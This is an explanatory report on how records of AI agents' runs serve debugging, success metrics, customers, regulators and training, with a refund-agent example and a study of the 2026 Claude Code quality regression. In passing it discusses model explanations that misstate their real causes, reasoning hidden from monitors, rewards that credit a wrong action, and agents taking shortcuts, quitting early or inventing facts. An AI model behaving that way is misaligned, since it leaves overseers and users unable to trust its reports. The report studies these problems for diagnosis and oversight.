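# What records of AI agents' behaviour are used for besides security: debugging, measuring success, informing users, compliance and retraining

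## What is recorded when an agent works, and who wants the record

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool can be a search function, a file editor, a customer database or a payment system. The model only produces text. Software called the harness gives it instructions, carries out the tool calls in its output, returns the results and repeats the cycle until the model produces a final answer. A run is one attempt at one task, from request to final answer.

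The harness can record each step of a run: what the model received, what it produced, which tools ran, and how long everything took. Security teams read these records to catch attackers and misuse. Developers also use them to find faults, and managers use them to count completed tasks. Customers ask what happened to their money, regulators check that a company kept its logs, and companies that build models train the next version on records of old runs.

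*A Taxonomy of AgentOps for Enabling Observability of Foundation Model based Agents* (Dong, Lu and Zhu, 2024), an early paper in the field, reviews the tools available at the time and sets out what a team should be able to trace over an agent's life, from development to daily use. Research has grown quickly since then. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on agents' logs up to August 2026, narrowing 117 candidate papers to 90.

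An agent's steps are worth recording because the final answer doesn't reliably show how the agent reached it. In an ordinary program, a developer fixes the order of operations in advance, and anyone can look it up in the code. In an agent, the model's output at each step determines the next one, so two runs on the same request can take different routes and still end in the same answer. That answer is just the last piece of text the model produced, and it may describe the earlier steps accurately, vaguely or wrongly.

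### One run of a refund agent

Suppose a kitchen goods shop lets an agent handle refunds. On 16 November a customer writes that the kettle they bought in October leaks and asks for a refund. The customer has bought two kettles from the shop. Order 4417, from October, is the leaking one and cost $65. Order 4471, from November, cost $40 and works.

The harness starts a run by sending the model its standing instructions, the customer's message and descriptions of two tools, `find_orders` and `issue_refund`. The model outputs a request to call `find_orders` for this customer. The harness queries the shop's database, then calls the model again with the whole history plus the result, since the model retains nothing between calls. This time the model outputs a request to refund order 4471. The payment system checks that the order exists, that it belongs to this customer and that nobody has refunded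 it before. All three checks pass, so it pays out $40 and returns a confirmation. A third call to the model produces the final answer, which tells the customer that the shop has refunded their kettle and that the money should reach their card within five working days.

The customer is $25 short and does not know it yet. The final answer is correct in one sense, because the shop did refund a kettle.

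Engineers store a run like this as a set of spans. A span records one operation, with its start, its end, some named attributes and a pointer to its parent operation. The spans of one run form a tree called a trace. The names below follow OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for monitoring software. An agent call is named `invoke_agent`, a model call `chat` and a tool execution `execute_tool`, each followed by the name of the agent, model or tool. Tokens are the word fragments that models process and providers bill for.

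| Span | Start (s) | Duration (s) | Input tokens | Output tokens | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund_agent` | 0.00 | 7.25 | 6,280 | 161 | none |
| ↳ `chat example-model` | 0.05 | 1.60 | 1,850 | 42 | none |
| ↳ `execute_tool find_orders` | 1.70 | 0.25 | – | – | none |
| ↳ `chat example-model` | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2,140 | 58 | none |
| ↳ `execute_tool issue_refund` | 4.35 | 0.80 | – | – | none |
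| ↳ `chat example-model` | 5.20 | 2.00 | 2,290 | 61 | none |

An engineer can see from this that the three model calls took 5.90 of the 7.25 seconds, so a faster database would barely shorten the customer's wait. The harness used 0.30 seconds between operations. Input tokens grow with each call because the harness resends the history, and the growth gives a rough measure of what the tools returned. The second call has 290 more input tokens than the first, of which 42 are the model's own earlier output, leaving about 248 for the result of `find_orders`. The top row carries totals, so a dashboard that adds up all six rows will report twice the real token consumption.

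Nothing in the trace shows that the agent paid the wrong refund. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires an `error.type` attribute on a span only if the operation ended in an error, and its examples are failures such as a timeout or a server error. A wrong refund is not that kind of error, so a chart of error rates would count this run as successful.

The table also omits both order numbers, as a default trace would. In OpenTelemetry's conventions, a tool call's arguments and result are optional attributes that somebody has to switch on. A default trace therefore records that `issue_refund` ran for 0.80 seconds and succeeded, but not what was refunded.

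Quite different faults could produce the same six rows. A programmer might have set `find_orders` to return only the newest order, so that the model never received the October kettle order. The instructions might still have contained an old rule to refund the most recent purchase of the item named. Or the model might have received both orders and sensible instructions, and written 4471 instead of 4417. An engineer who knew how long one order's entry usually runs might find the 248 tokens suspicious, but would still have to infer the cause. If the text of the prompts and results were on file, the engineer could identify the fault with a minute's reading.

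People who evaluate or train agents usually want the same run as a trajectory, which is the ordered sequence of observations, reasoning and actions: the customer's message, the call to `find_orders`, the list of orders, the call to `issue_refund` with its order number, the confirmation, the answer. The text matters much more here than the timings, because a trace without text shows only "model, tool, model, tool, model", which isn't enough to grade the run or train on it.

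### Where recording attaches and what it captures

A team can attach its recording inside the harness or at the harness's boundary. Wang and colleagues call these integrated instrumentation and boundary interception.

A developer can record calls inside the harness by wrapping the function that calls the model, or by using the framework's hooks, so that every call opens and closes a span. This gives direct access to information that exists only in the harness, such as which run a call belongs to and which agent made it. Some harnesses have this recording built in. For example, Anthropic's Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) exports which tools an agent called, how long each model request took, how many tokens it used and where failures occurred.

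Where no such support exists, somebody has to find suitable places to attach tracing to the new framework, map the framework's operations to the standard names, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry considers this enough work that it has been trying out a team of agents to do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

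Small choices about what a span covers change the figures. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) gives the example of automatic retries. Suppose the provider refuses a call because of heavy traffic, and the harness tries again and succeeds. If the span covers only the second attempt, the record shows one fast call and leaves out the time the customer spent waiting. OpenTelemetry's convention is that one span should cover the whole operation, including retries.

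Tool calls are a common source of gaps in traces. Application code often runs tools directly, where ready-made tracing doesn't capture them, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to instrument those calls by hand. If nobody at the shop had done this for `issue_refund`, the trace would omit the only step that moved money, leaving an unexplained gap of 0.90 seconds between the second and third model calls.

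Recording at the boundary means observing the traffic between the harness and everything else. A gateway between the shop and its model provider would register three model calls. The payment system's own log would show a $40 refund on order 4471, even if the harness crashed a moment later or had no tracing built in. Recording can also take place in the operating system. A tool that OpenTelemetry (2026) brought to version 1.0 in October captures metrics and traces from running Linux applications without changes to their source code, starting with request rates, errors, delays and which services depend on which. Records made at the boundary lack context, so the three model calls and the refund would appear as four separate events. To link them into one run, the harness has to pass along a shared identifier, which means the shop has to modify the harness after all. A shop with real money at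 stake would probably want records from both the harness and the boundary, if only to check one against the other.

As to what a recorder can capture, Wang and colleagues distinguish five kinds of information. In the refund run they would be:

- the execution context, meaning the state of the agent and how it relates to other agents or parts of the workflow;
- the inputs and results of each operation, such as the customer's message, the list of orders and the order number;
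- runtime metadata, meaning the times, token counts and costs;
- any reasoning that the model exposed on its way to an action;
- permission information, such as a rule that lets the agent refund up to $100 without asking a member of staff.

Their criteria require a log to contain the actual inputs and results, not just identifiers, timestamps and a success flag. The default trace of the refund run does not meet this requirement. It also fails on reasoning and permissions, but does well on metadata.

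### Why the text is usually missing

Content capture means recording the text of prompts, answers and tool results. OpenTelemetry advises that tracing software should leave it off unless the user opts in, because the text is sensitive and often large. The setting that controls capture defaults to `NO_CONTENT`. Storage costs money, regulations may restrict what a company can keep, and the engineers who monitor response times often should not be reading customers' letters. Holloran adds that a company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database.

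OpenTelemetry describes two ways to record the text. A team can write it onto the spans themselves, which suits test systems, or production systems whose trace storage already satisfies the privacy rules. Or the team can store the text separately and put only a reference on the span, which the project recommends for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. The shop's operations staff could then see that a refund took 0.80 seconds, but only an authorised investigator could follow the reference to the customer's message. Whether the shop or its supplier may use the text for other purposes depends on contracts and privacy settings.

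Some products are instead built to record content in detail. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* explains how an organisation can send what the company calls the full audit trail of Claude's add-ins for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook to a collector the organisation runs itself. The trail includes prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and references to documents. The same standard can carry a record with no text or one with nearly everything, so knowing only that a company has traces gives little idea of what it can reconstruct.

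### A standard that is still moving

The names in the refund trace come from OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI and may change. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which defines `invoke_agent`, has the status "Development", as does the companion document on model and tool calls. The project has since moved these conventions to their own repository. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for model traffic, traces the move to version 1.42.0 of the core conventions. Holloran reports that everything in the new repository still had Development status as of 4 December 2026, and advises developers to pin their versions and avoid building dashboards they could not rename.

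The advice is sound. In the documents from before the move, the attribute for tokens written to a provider's cache has `cache_creation` in its name, while Holloran's December code has `cache_write`. A query for one name misses data recorded under the other, and the empty result is easy to mistake for a zero. OpenTelemetry has also asked that existing tracing software keep emitting its old version of the conventions by default and offer the newest as an option, which protects old dashboards but leaves several sets of names in use.

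Even when records use the same field names, the numbers can mean different things. Providers can cache the opening of a prompt and charge less for it on the next call. Suppose that in the second model call of the refund run, 1,850 of the 2,140 input tokens came from such a cache. Under OpenTelemetry's convention, the trace should record the total, 2,140. OpenAI's token field includes cached tokens, so it would also show 2,140. Anthropic's `input_tokens` field counts only uncached tokens and would show 290. As Holloran points out, a developer who copies each provider's field into the trace unchanged will end up with a chart on which one company looks almost free. TrueFoundry notes more generally that two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call is. Wang and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from the research literature, that records with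 a uniform structure need not be equivalent in meaning.

Companies have adopted the format anyway. On 14 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* that customers could export traces from its Managed Agents service, from the interface developers use to call its models directly, and from its development kits. The feature, in public beta, sends each agent turn, model call and tool use to the customer's monitoring product, with its latency, token counts and identifiers. The announcement lists uses well beyond security, including finding the service behind a slow or failed step, turning real traces into tests, measuring whether a change helped, and tracking token use by team.

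It also recommends reviewing an agent's traces and then widening its access "as it proves reliable". That is reasonable, but the review depends heavily on what the traces record. If they record only latency, tokens and identifiers, the refund agent looks faultless. A shop that raised the agent's refund limit on that basis would be doing so only because there were no error messages.

### Reasoning that the record lacks

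Content capture would show whether the October order was in the list. If it was, and the instructions were correct, the developer then wants to know why the model's output contained 4471, which is harder to learn from any log.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or call a tool. This text might help explain what the agent did, but the harness often doesn't receive it. A provider may keep the full reasoning on its own servers and return only the answer or a summary of the reasoning. A deployer can record only what the provider returns, so Wang and colleagues count reasoning as recorded only where the agent explicitly exposed it.

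Sometimes there is no written reasoning to withhold, because the computation that leads to a tool call can happen entirely inside the network. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Even a complete record of a model's reasoning may not show what caused its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, arranged so that the right answer in the examples was always option A. The models then chose A more often, but their written explanations gave other reasons and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Those models are long out of date, and the rates may differ in current ones, but the experiment established that a fluent explanation can misstate what caused the answer.

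In the refund run, the reasoning before the second tool call might read: "The customer wants a refund for a kettle. The most recent kettle order is 4471." The model may have chosen the order for that reason, or it may tend to pick whichever order is listed first and have mentioned recency only as an afterthought. The log alone can't settle this, but the developer can test it by taking the recorded prompt, reversing the list, and calling the model twenty times to see whether it refunds the order listed first or the most recent one. The test requires the exact text the model received, so that text is worth keeping even for people who don't trust written reasoning.

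### One trace, five questions

Wang and colleagues write that "Detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence." This is a judgement based on comparing studies, and it has no error rate. The refund run still makes it easy to defend, because people want to establish very different things from the same six spans, and the evidence may be sufficient for some of those purposes but not others.

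The developer wants to know what to change. If `find_orders` cut the list short, the fix is a line of code. If an old rule caused the mistake, someone has to rewrite the instructions. If the model confused two similar numbers, the shop might add a step that compares the order date with the customer's message before any money moves. To find out, the developer needs the text and the version of everything that was running. OpenTelemetry has separate attributes for the model the harness requested, the model that responded, and the agent's version. But recording the instructions is optional, so if somebody edited them the day before without changing the version number, a default trace won't show the change.

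A manager cares less about this run than about the ten thousand others, and wants to know what share of refunds went to the right order and what each one cost. The cost can be calculated well from the traces if the token counts are accurate and the price list is current. The share of correct refunds is harder to measure, because the easiest thing to count is runs without errors, and a run can refund the wrong order without an error. A real success rate needs a standard from outside the trace, such as a sample of runs checked by staff or a count of customers who wrote in again. Managers have good reason to ask these questions. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 Deloitte report in which 74% of surveyed companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, while 21% had a mature model for governing them.

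The customer wants to know which order the shop refunded, how much it paid and how to get the mistake reversed, and has no use for a span tree. The result of `issue_refund` contained these details, but none of them reached the customer. If the harness had printed the order number and amount beneath the model's answer, the customer would probably have spotted the error within a minute, sooner than any of the shop's monitoring. The shop also depends on the customer to say which kettle leaked. They happened to write "October", but if they had written only that their kettle leaked, even a complete log would not show which one.

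A regulator is less interested in the wrong kettle than in the company's conduct. Did the shop allow the agent to pay refunds on its own, and up to what sum? Could a member of staff have stopped it? Did the shop keep the log, for how long, and could anyone have altered it since? Information about permissions matters more for these questions than token counts. So does retention, which can't be established from a single trace. The law requires some companies to keep logs.

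A model trainer wants to know what the model should have produced at the second call and how to make that output more likely next time. This requires the whole trajectory, including the text, and a reward, which is the number that training tries to increase. Suppose the trainer computes the reward from what is easiest to find in the trace, and gives full marks when `issue_refund` succeeds and the customer does not write back that day. The refund of order 4471 then earns full marks, even though it was for the wrong kettle. If a misleading record leads a developer or manager to a wrong conclusion, somebody may later correct it. In training, the error goes into the next model's weights and makes that model slightly more likely to repeat the mistake.

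## Finding a fault in a deployed agent: Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, is a harness that lets a Claude model read and edit files and run commands. It usually runs in a terminal on the developer's own computer. In the spring of 2026 many of its heaviest users complained that it had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that developers said Claude increasingly failed to follow instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work.

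The records needed to explain this were split between users and Anthropic. Users had session files on their own disks, containing their messages and the agent's tool calls. (A session is one continuing conversation with the agent and can contain many runs.) Anthropic had measurements from its servers and knew what it had changed and when, but its engineers could not freely read users' conversations. One user tried to diagnose the problem from session files alone. Three weeks later Anthropic published its own diagnosis, which only partly matched the user's.

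### One programmer's session files

The user's analysis became known through a bug report in Claude Code's GitHub repository. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates the report to 2 April. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* connected the account that filed it to Stella Laurenzo, AMD's senior director of AI. Press reports, including InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), have often credited Laurenzo with the whole analysis.

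Laurenzo filed the report, but the logs and the tools for analysing them came from another programmer, Ben Vanik, whose *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026) gives the full text. On the discussion site Hacker News, a user called noxa claimed authorship of the report in a reply to Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, and linked to a script in Vanik's GitHub account. A note at the top of the report says that Claude wrote it from Vanik's data, and a note at the end identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6, the one under suspicion.

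The numbers therefore come from one person's work on four systems programming projects. They cover 62 days, from 30 January to 1 April, and are based on 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Vanik had lost most of his January logs, which he says Claude deleted, so few records remain from the period he remembered as good.

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | 24 Mar–1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
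| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| User interrupts per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |

Reads per edit roughly measures how much the agent read before changing anything. An agent that edits a file it hasn't read can easily break it, and Vanik gives the example of new code inserted between a function and the comment describing it. An interrupt means the user pressed Escape to stop the agent. Self-corrections are phrases such as "oh wait" and "hmm, actually" in the agent's output.

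Vanik also wanted to know how much the model had reasoned before acting. In early March, Claude Code began leaving the text of the model's reasoning out of the session files. Every reasoning block in Vanik's files had its text up to 4 March, and none did from 12 March. Each block still carried a signature, a long string of unreadable characters. In 7,146 blocks that had both, the length of the signature and the length of the text had a correlation of 0.971, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 94% of the variation. Vanik's tables imply that he estimated the length of the missing text by dividing the signature's length by roughly 2.65, so that a signature of 1,464 characters stood for 553 characters of reasoning.

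According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, the signature is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the harness returns with the next request so that the server can restore the text. More reasoning makes a longer copy, so the signature's length can be used to estimate how much the model reasoned. The readable text is only a summary written by a different model. Vanik's "characters of reasoning" are therefore characters of summary, and his estimates are better for comparing periods than as absolute amounts.

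By this estimate, the median reasoning block shrank from about 2,200 characters before 9 February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. The late February figure doesn't depend on the signatures, because the text was still in the files and could be measured directly. But the median per block could fall even if the total didn't. The model can reason before its first tool call and again between later ones, so it could have split the same amount of reasoning into more blocks. Vanik's analysis gives no totals per task.

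### Cherny's reply

Cherny answered on GitHub and copied the reply to Hacker News. He wrote that the setting that hid the reasoning, `redact-thinking-2026-02-12`, was "a UI-only change" and affected neither the reasoning nor the budget for it. Claude Code hid the text because most people didn't look at it, and skipping the summaries made responses faster. Users could restore the summaries by setting `showThinkingSummaries` to true. Cherny suspected that Claude had worked from transcripts with no reasoning text and treated the missing text as missing reasoning.

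That suspicion does not account for the signatures, which Vanik used because the text was gone. Still, Vanik's own estimates support Cherny on the main point. The median was about 560 characters just before the hiding began and about 600 once it was complete. If hiding the text had also cut the reasoning, the estimate should have dropped. Vanik's summary nevertheless says that the hiding "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality. The dates match the day users began to complain, but not any fall in the amount of reasoning.

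Cherny accepted that reasoning might have become shorter and named two changes that would have affected it:

- On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, adaptive thinking became the default. The model now determined how long to reason on each request, where earlier versions had worked to a fixed budget.
- On 3 March the default effort level for Opus 4.6 became medium. Effort is a setting that controls how much work the model puts into a response, including how much it reasons. Cherny said that medium gave most users the best balance of quality, speed and cost, and that a dialog had told them about the change.

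Vanik, writing as noxa, replied that he had effort at the maximum and adaptive thinking switched off, so neither default should have affected him. He believed that Anthropic was varying the amount of reasoning with the load on its servers and had hidden the text so that customers wouldn't notice. His evidence is weak, consisting mainly of hourly medians from his own sessions. After 8 March these ranged from 373 characters at 7 p.m. Pacific time to 3,281 at 1 a.m., but the 1 a.m. figure came from just 13 blocks. The medians also depend on what he was doing at each hour. Anthropic has said that it never intentionally degrades its models.

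Anthropic now omits reasoning text by default on every model from Opus 4.7 onward, though customers still pay for the hidden tokens. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening his own session logs to read the reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text. Users disagree about how useful it is to see this text, but anyone repeating Vanik's calibration on a newer model would need to have turned on the summaries before the problem started.

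### Anthropic's three causes

On 23 April Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes in the company's products. Anthropic found no fault in the interface developers use to call its models directly or in the servers that run the models.

| Change | Began | Ended | Days within Vanik's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 29 |
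| Old reasoning cleared repeatedly after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | 7 |
| Instruction limiting the length of the agent's text | 16 April | 20 April | 0 |

The first was Anthropic's deliberate choice to make medium effort the default. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. When users complained, the company added notices and a selector to make the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium.

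It would be easy to read that as approval. But a usage record can only show that somebody left a setting alone, not whether they liked it or knew it existed. One commenter on Hacker News hadn't noticed the change until the quality of the output collapsed, and reckoned that it had cost about a day's work. Anthropic now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff". (It dates it to 4 March, a day later than Cherny did.)

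The instruction about length came with Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot. Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. The instruction passed several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

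A loss of that size is hard to detect. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks and a new instruction lowers this to 67%. A team would need about 3,750 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, though fewer if it tested both versions on the same tasks. No user could notice the difference from a week's work, and a small test suite would probably miss it too.

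Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the normal variation in feedback. That variation is considerable. In the Hacker News discussion of *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a user called bityard described asking Claude several times to plan the same small app, with the same settings. By bityard's account, the first plan was beautiful, the next three were far worse, and a later one was about as good as the first.

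### How the caching bug worked

Like the refund agent, Claude Code resends the whole conversation with every model call. The server caches the earlier messages, so it normally has to process only the latest one. After about an hour without activity, the conversation drops out of the cache, and the server has to process all of it again on the next request.

Replying to a user on Hacker News, Cherny explained why this mattered. If someone left a 900,000-token conversation for an hour, their next message would use up a significant share of their usage limit, especially on the cheaper Pro plan. Anthropic had tried advising users on social media and adding a tip to the product. It then tried removing old tool results, messages or reasoning from these stale sessions, and removing reasoning worked best.

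The harness was meant to clear old reasoning only once, on the first request after an idle hour, by attaching an instruction called `clear_thinking_20251015` with a `keep` value of 1. Anthropic's *Context editing* defines `keep` as the number of recent turns of reasoning the server retains. The cache was already gone by then, so a shorter prompt would be cheaper to process. After that request, the harness was supposed to go back to sending reasoning in full.

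Suppose a user left a session after 20 turns of reasoning and sent a new message 70 minutes later. The server kept only the reasoning from turn 20, as planned. Reasoning from new turns should then have accumulated, but because of the bug, the harness attached the clearing instruction to every later request until the user closed the program. At turn 24, the model therefore received only the reasoning from turn 23. Its edits and tool calls were still in the conversation, but most of the reasons for them were missing. If the user sent a follow-up while a tool was still running, a new turn began, and even the reasoning from the job in progress disappeared.

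Anthropic says users experienced this as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. It probably also explains why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A server can reuse a cached prompt only up to the first point where the new prompt differs. Each deletion changed something earlier in the conversation, so the feature used more tokens, although it was meant to save them.

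The faulty code got through several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in stale sessions, so tests that started a fresh session could not trigger it. Two unrelated changes also made the bug harder to find: an experiment with message queues that ran only inside the company, and a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards, they ran Anthropic's automated reviewer on the faulty code. It found the bug when using Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant repositories, but not when using Opus 4.6.

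Anthropic calls stale sessions a "corner case", but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem. He estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in new ones. Anthropic could have checked how common this was without reading anyone's code, by using timestamps to count the sessions that resume after an hour.

Vanik's files would have been little help in finding this bug, even for the week in which they overlap with it. The server clears the reasoning after a request arrives, while the copy on the user's computer stays complete, so a developer reading the session file would see no sign that the model had stopped receiving most of it. But the documentation also describes a field in the server's response that reports how many turns of reasoning the server has just cleared. In an affected session, that number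 would have been above zero on request after request instead of just once. An alert on that field would probably have caught the bug in days.

The faults wasted users' time and some of their usage allowance. Anthropic reset the limits for all subscribers on 23 April, but this did little for people whose limits were about to reset anyway and nothing for those who had already cancelled. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. An engineering executive quoted by LeadDev noted that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. Many customers still suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had been saving it by giving them a worse service. The company told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure,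 but maintained that the faults had specific technical causes. Users' session files can't settle that dispute, because they don't record why a company chose a setting.

### Checking Vanik's conclusion against his numbers

The dates make it hard to accept InfoQ's claim that the symptoms in the user's report "align closely with the three causes". The third cause began two weeks after Vanik's logs end, and the second overlaps with only their last seven days. The first fits better, but most of the decline had already happened when Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March. Reads per edit had fallen from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 5.2 the next week and 2.8 the week after.

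Something else must account for the February decline. The best candidate is the launch of Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking, which falls in the middle of Vanik's good period. Some of the good sessions therefore probably came from an older model with its own pattern of reading and editing. The analysis doesn't separate its figures by model, which is the first comparison a sceptic would want. Adaptive thinking may have mattered, but its effect can't be separated from that of a new model using these numbers.

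Vanik's workload also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. By early March he was running five to ten or more across ten projects. A change in the kind of work can lower the ratio even if a change in the amount does not, because writing new code in a young project needs less reading than repairing old code in a large one. By then agents were also starting other agents to do research, and these subagents accounted for 26% of March's requests. If one agent read a file and another edited it, the edit might count as made without reading. Vanik doesn't say how he handled such cases.

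The good period is also small. Vanik counts 72 edits without a prior read in those two weeks and gives this as 6.2% of edits, which implies about 1,160 edits in all, compared with about 14,900 for 8–23 March. The share of tool calls that were edits implies about 16,000 calls in the good period, or 7% of the total. The steepest rise in the table is in interrupts, but 0.9 per 1,000 calls gives a baseline of only about 15 presses of the Escape key, which a few bad afternoons would have doubled. Interrupts also depend on the user, who will watch an agent more closely and stop it sooner after losing trust in it.

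The most quoted evidence came from a script that Vanik wrote to stop the agent from giving up early. Whenever the agent tried to finish, the script searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "known limitation", "good stopping point" and "should I continue". If it found one, it blocked the agent from stopping and prompted it to continue. According to the analysis, the script blocked the agent 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before.

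Vanik added each phrase after a particular incident, so the script was bound to match the kind of behaviour that had prompted it. It also couldn't have recorded any matches before it existed. The count of zero would be good evidence if someone had run the finished list of phrases over the February sessions, since at the later rate those two weeks should have produced about 30 matches, but it is unclear from the analysis whether anyone did. Some matches may not have been faults. The script treats "existing bug" as an evasion because Vanik's rules are based on the assumption that all the code worked before the agent changed it, but an agent that reported a real old bug would trigger the same response.

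The total of 173 violations is uncertain as well. The table by type adds up to 149, and the table by day, which supposedly covers only some of the projects, adds up to 176. These differences are small, and no conclusion depends on them, but there are other errors, and it looks as though nobody checked the generated text against its tables. The text describes 5 p.m. as the hour with the least reasoning, at 423 characters, but the table beside it has 373 for 7 p.m. More seriously, the cost comparison lists 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model. Every prompt needs at least one request, so February's request count must be badly incomplete, and the claim that requests rose eightyfold in March can't be right.

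In this user's sessions, the agent's behaviour changed a great deal between early February and mid-March. It edited more often without looking first, its blocks of reasoning became shorter, and the user had to stop it more often. Several measures moved in the same direction over tens of thousands of later tool calls. The report's arithmetic errors are too small to reverse that, so a provider that received such a report would still have good reason to investigate.

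But the logs were not enough to show why the behaviour had changed, or whether it had changed for other people. Finding the cause would have required repeating the same tasks while changing one thing at a time. For example, someone could have taken fifty recorded tasks from February, restored the code to its earlier state, and run each task at high and medium effort, with adaptive thinking on and off. Vanik could have tested the settings he controlled this way, but only Anthropic could test changes on its own servers.

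### Reading users' conversations

Cherny had asked dissatisfied users to submit their sessions with the `/bug` command and post the identifiers on Hacker News. One user posted five, and Cherny read all five transcripts alongside the server's measurements. Every request had used high effort, so the new default couldn't be the cause. The model had produced no reasoning in the turns where the agent invented facts, such as a version number for the payment company Stripe's interface, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

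This took only hours, and it ruled out a cause that had not been ruled out using 6,852 session files, because Cherny could match a particular mistake to the settings and the amount of reasoning behind it. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested switching it off. The user did, and soon posted new failures. Five sessions from one person are a small sample. The April postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so it is unclear whether Anthropic ruled it out or dealt with it elsewhere.

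Cherny could read those conversations because the user had submitted them. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025 after an earlier run of complaints, had already described the difficulty. That time the faults were in the servers. One bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to machines set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong machines. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third, in the software that compiles the model's calculations for Google's chips, sometimes discarded the most likely next token.

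Anthropic's evaluations missed these bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. The company's privacy and security controls also limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those the user hasn't reported as feedback. Anthropic wrote that this protects users but keeps engineers from examining the interactions they need "to identify or reproduce bugs". One of the three bugs appeared or disappeared depending on which other operations ran around it and whether debugging tools were on. A general complaint that quality has dropped gives an engineer very little help in finding a fault like that.

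The company proposed to develop evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and to build tools for investigating users' feedback without compromising their privacy. It also asked people to keep reporting bad answers. After the April postmortem, a commenter called data-ottawa asked on Hacker News why the evaluations promised in September hadn't caught the caching bug or the harmful instruction. Part of the answer, judging from Anthropic's account, may be that an evaluation on production systems will miss a bug that appears only after an hour of inactivity, unless the test includes that inactivity. In the postmortem, the company promised that more of its staff would use the same version as the public, that it would run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's instructions,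 and that it would introduce risky changes gradually.

In both postmortems the company says users' reports helped it find the faults, and in April it singled out people who had used the feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. Asking users' permission to examine their sessions is a reasonable way to reconcile privacy with debugging, but it produces a skewed sample. One commenter told Cherny that switching off adaptive thinking had made a huge difference, but could not provide the session identifiers. People who work on confidential code often can't share theirs, and their sessions may well fail in different ways from other people's.

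Some faults can be detected without reading the text of anyone's session. Repeated cache misses in a resumed session or the count of cleared turns would have pointed to the caching bug. Vanik asked for a similar measure that users could see, a count of reasoning tokens in every server response, even when the reasoning itself is hidden. With that count, he would not have needed to estimate the amount of reasoning from the length of an encrypted string.

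## Locating the step that went wrong: tests of automatic diagnosis

Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause of one bug in Claude Code. A company whose agents fail thousands of times a day can't give each failure that much attention, so researchers have tried giving a language model the record of a failed run and asking it which step caused the failure. They call this failure attribution.

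In most of the tests, the task is to find the decisive error, which *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would make the run succeed. In the refund run, that could be the second model call, where the model wrote 4471 instead of 4417. The final answer was also misleading, but correcting it would not have refunded the customer's missing $25.

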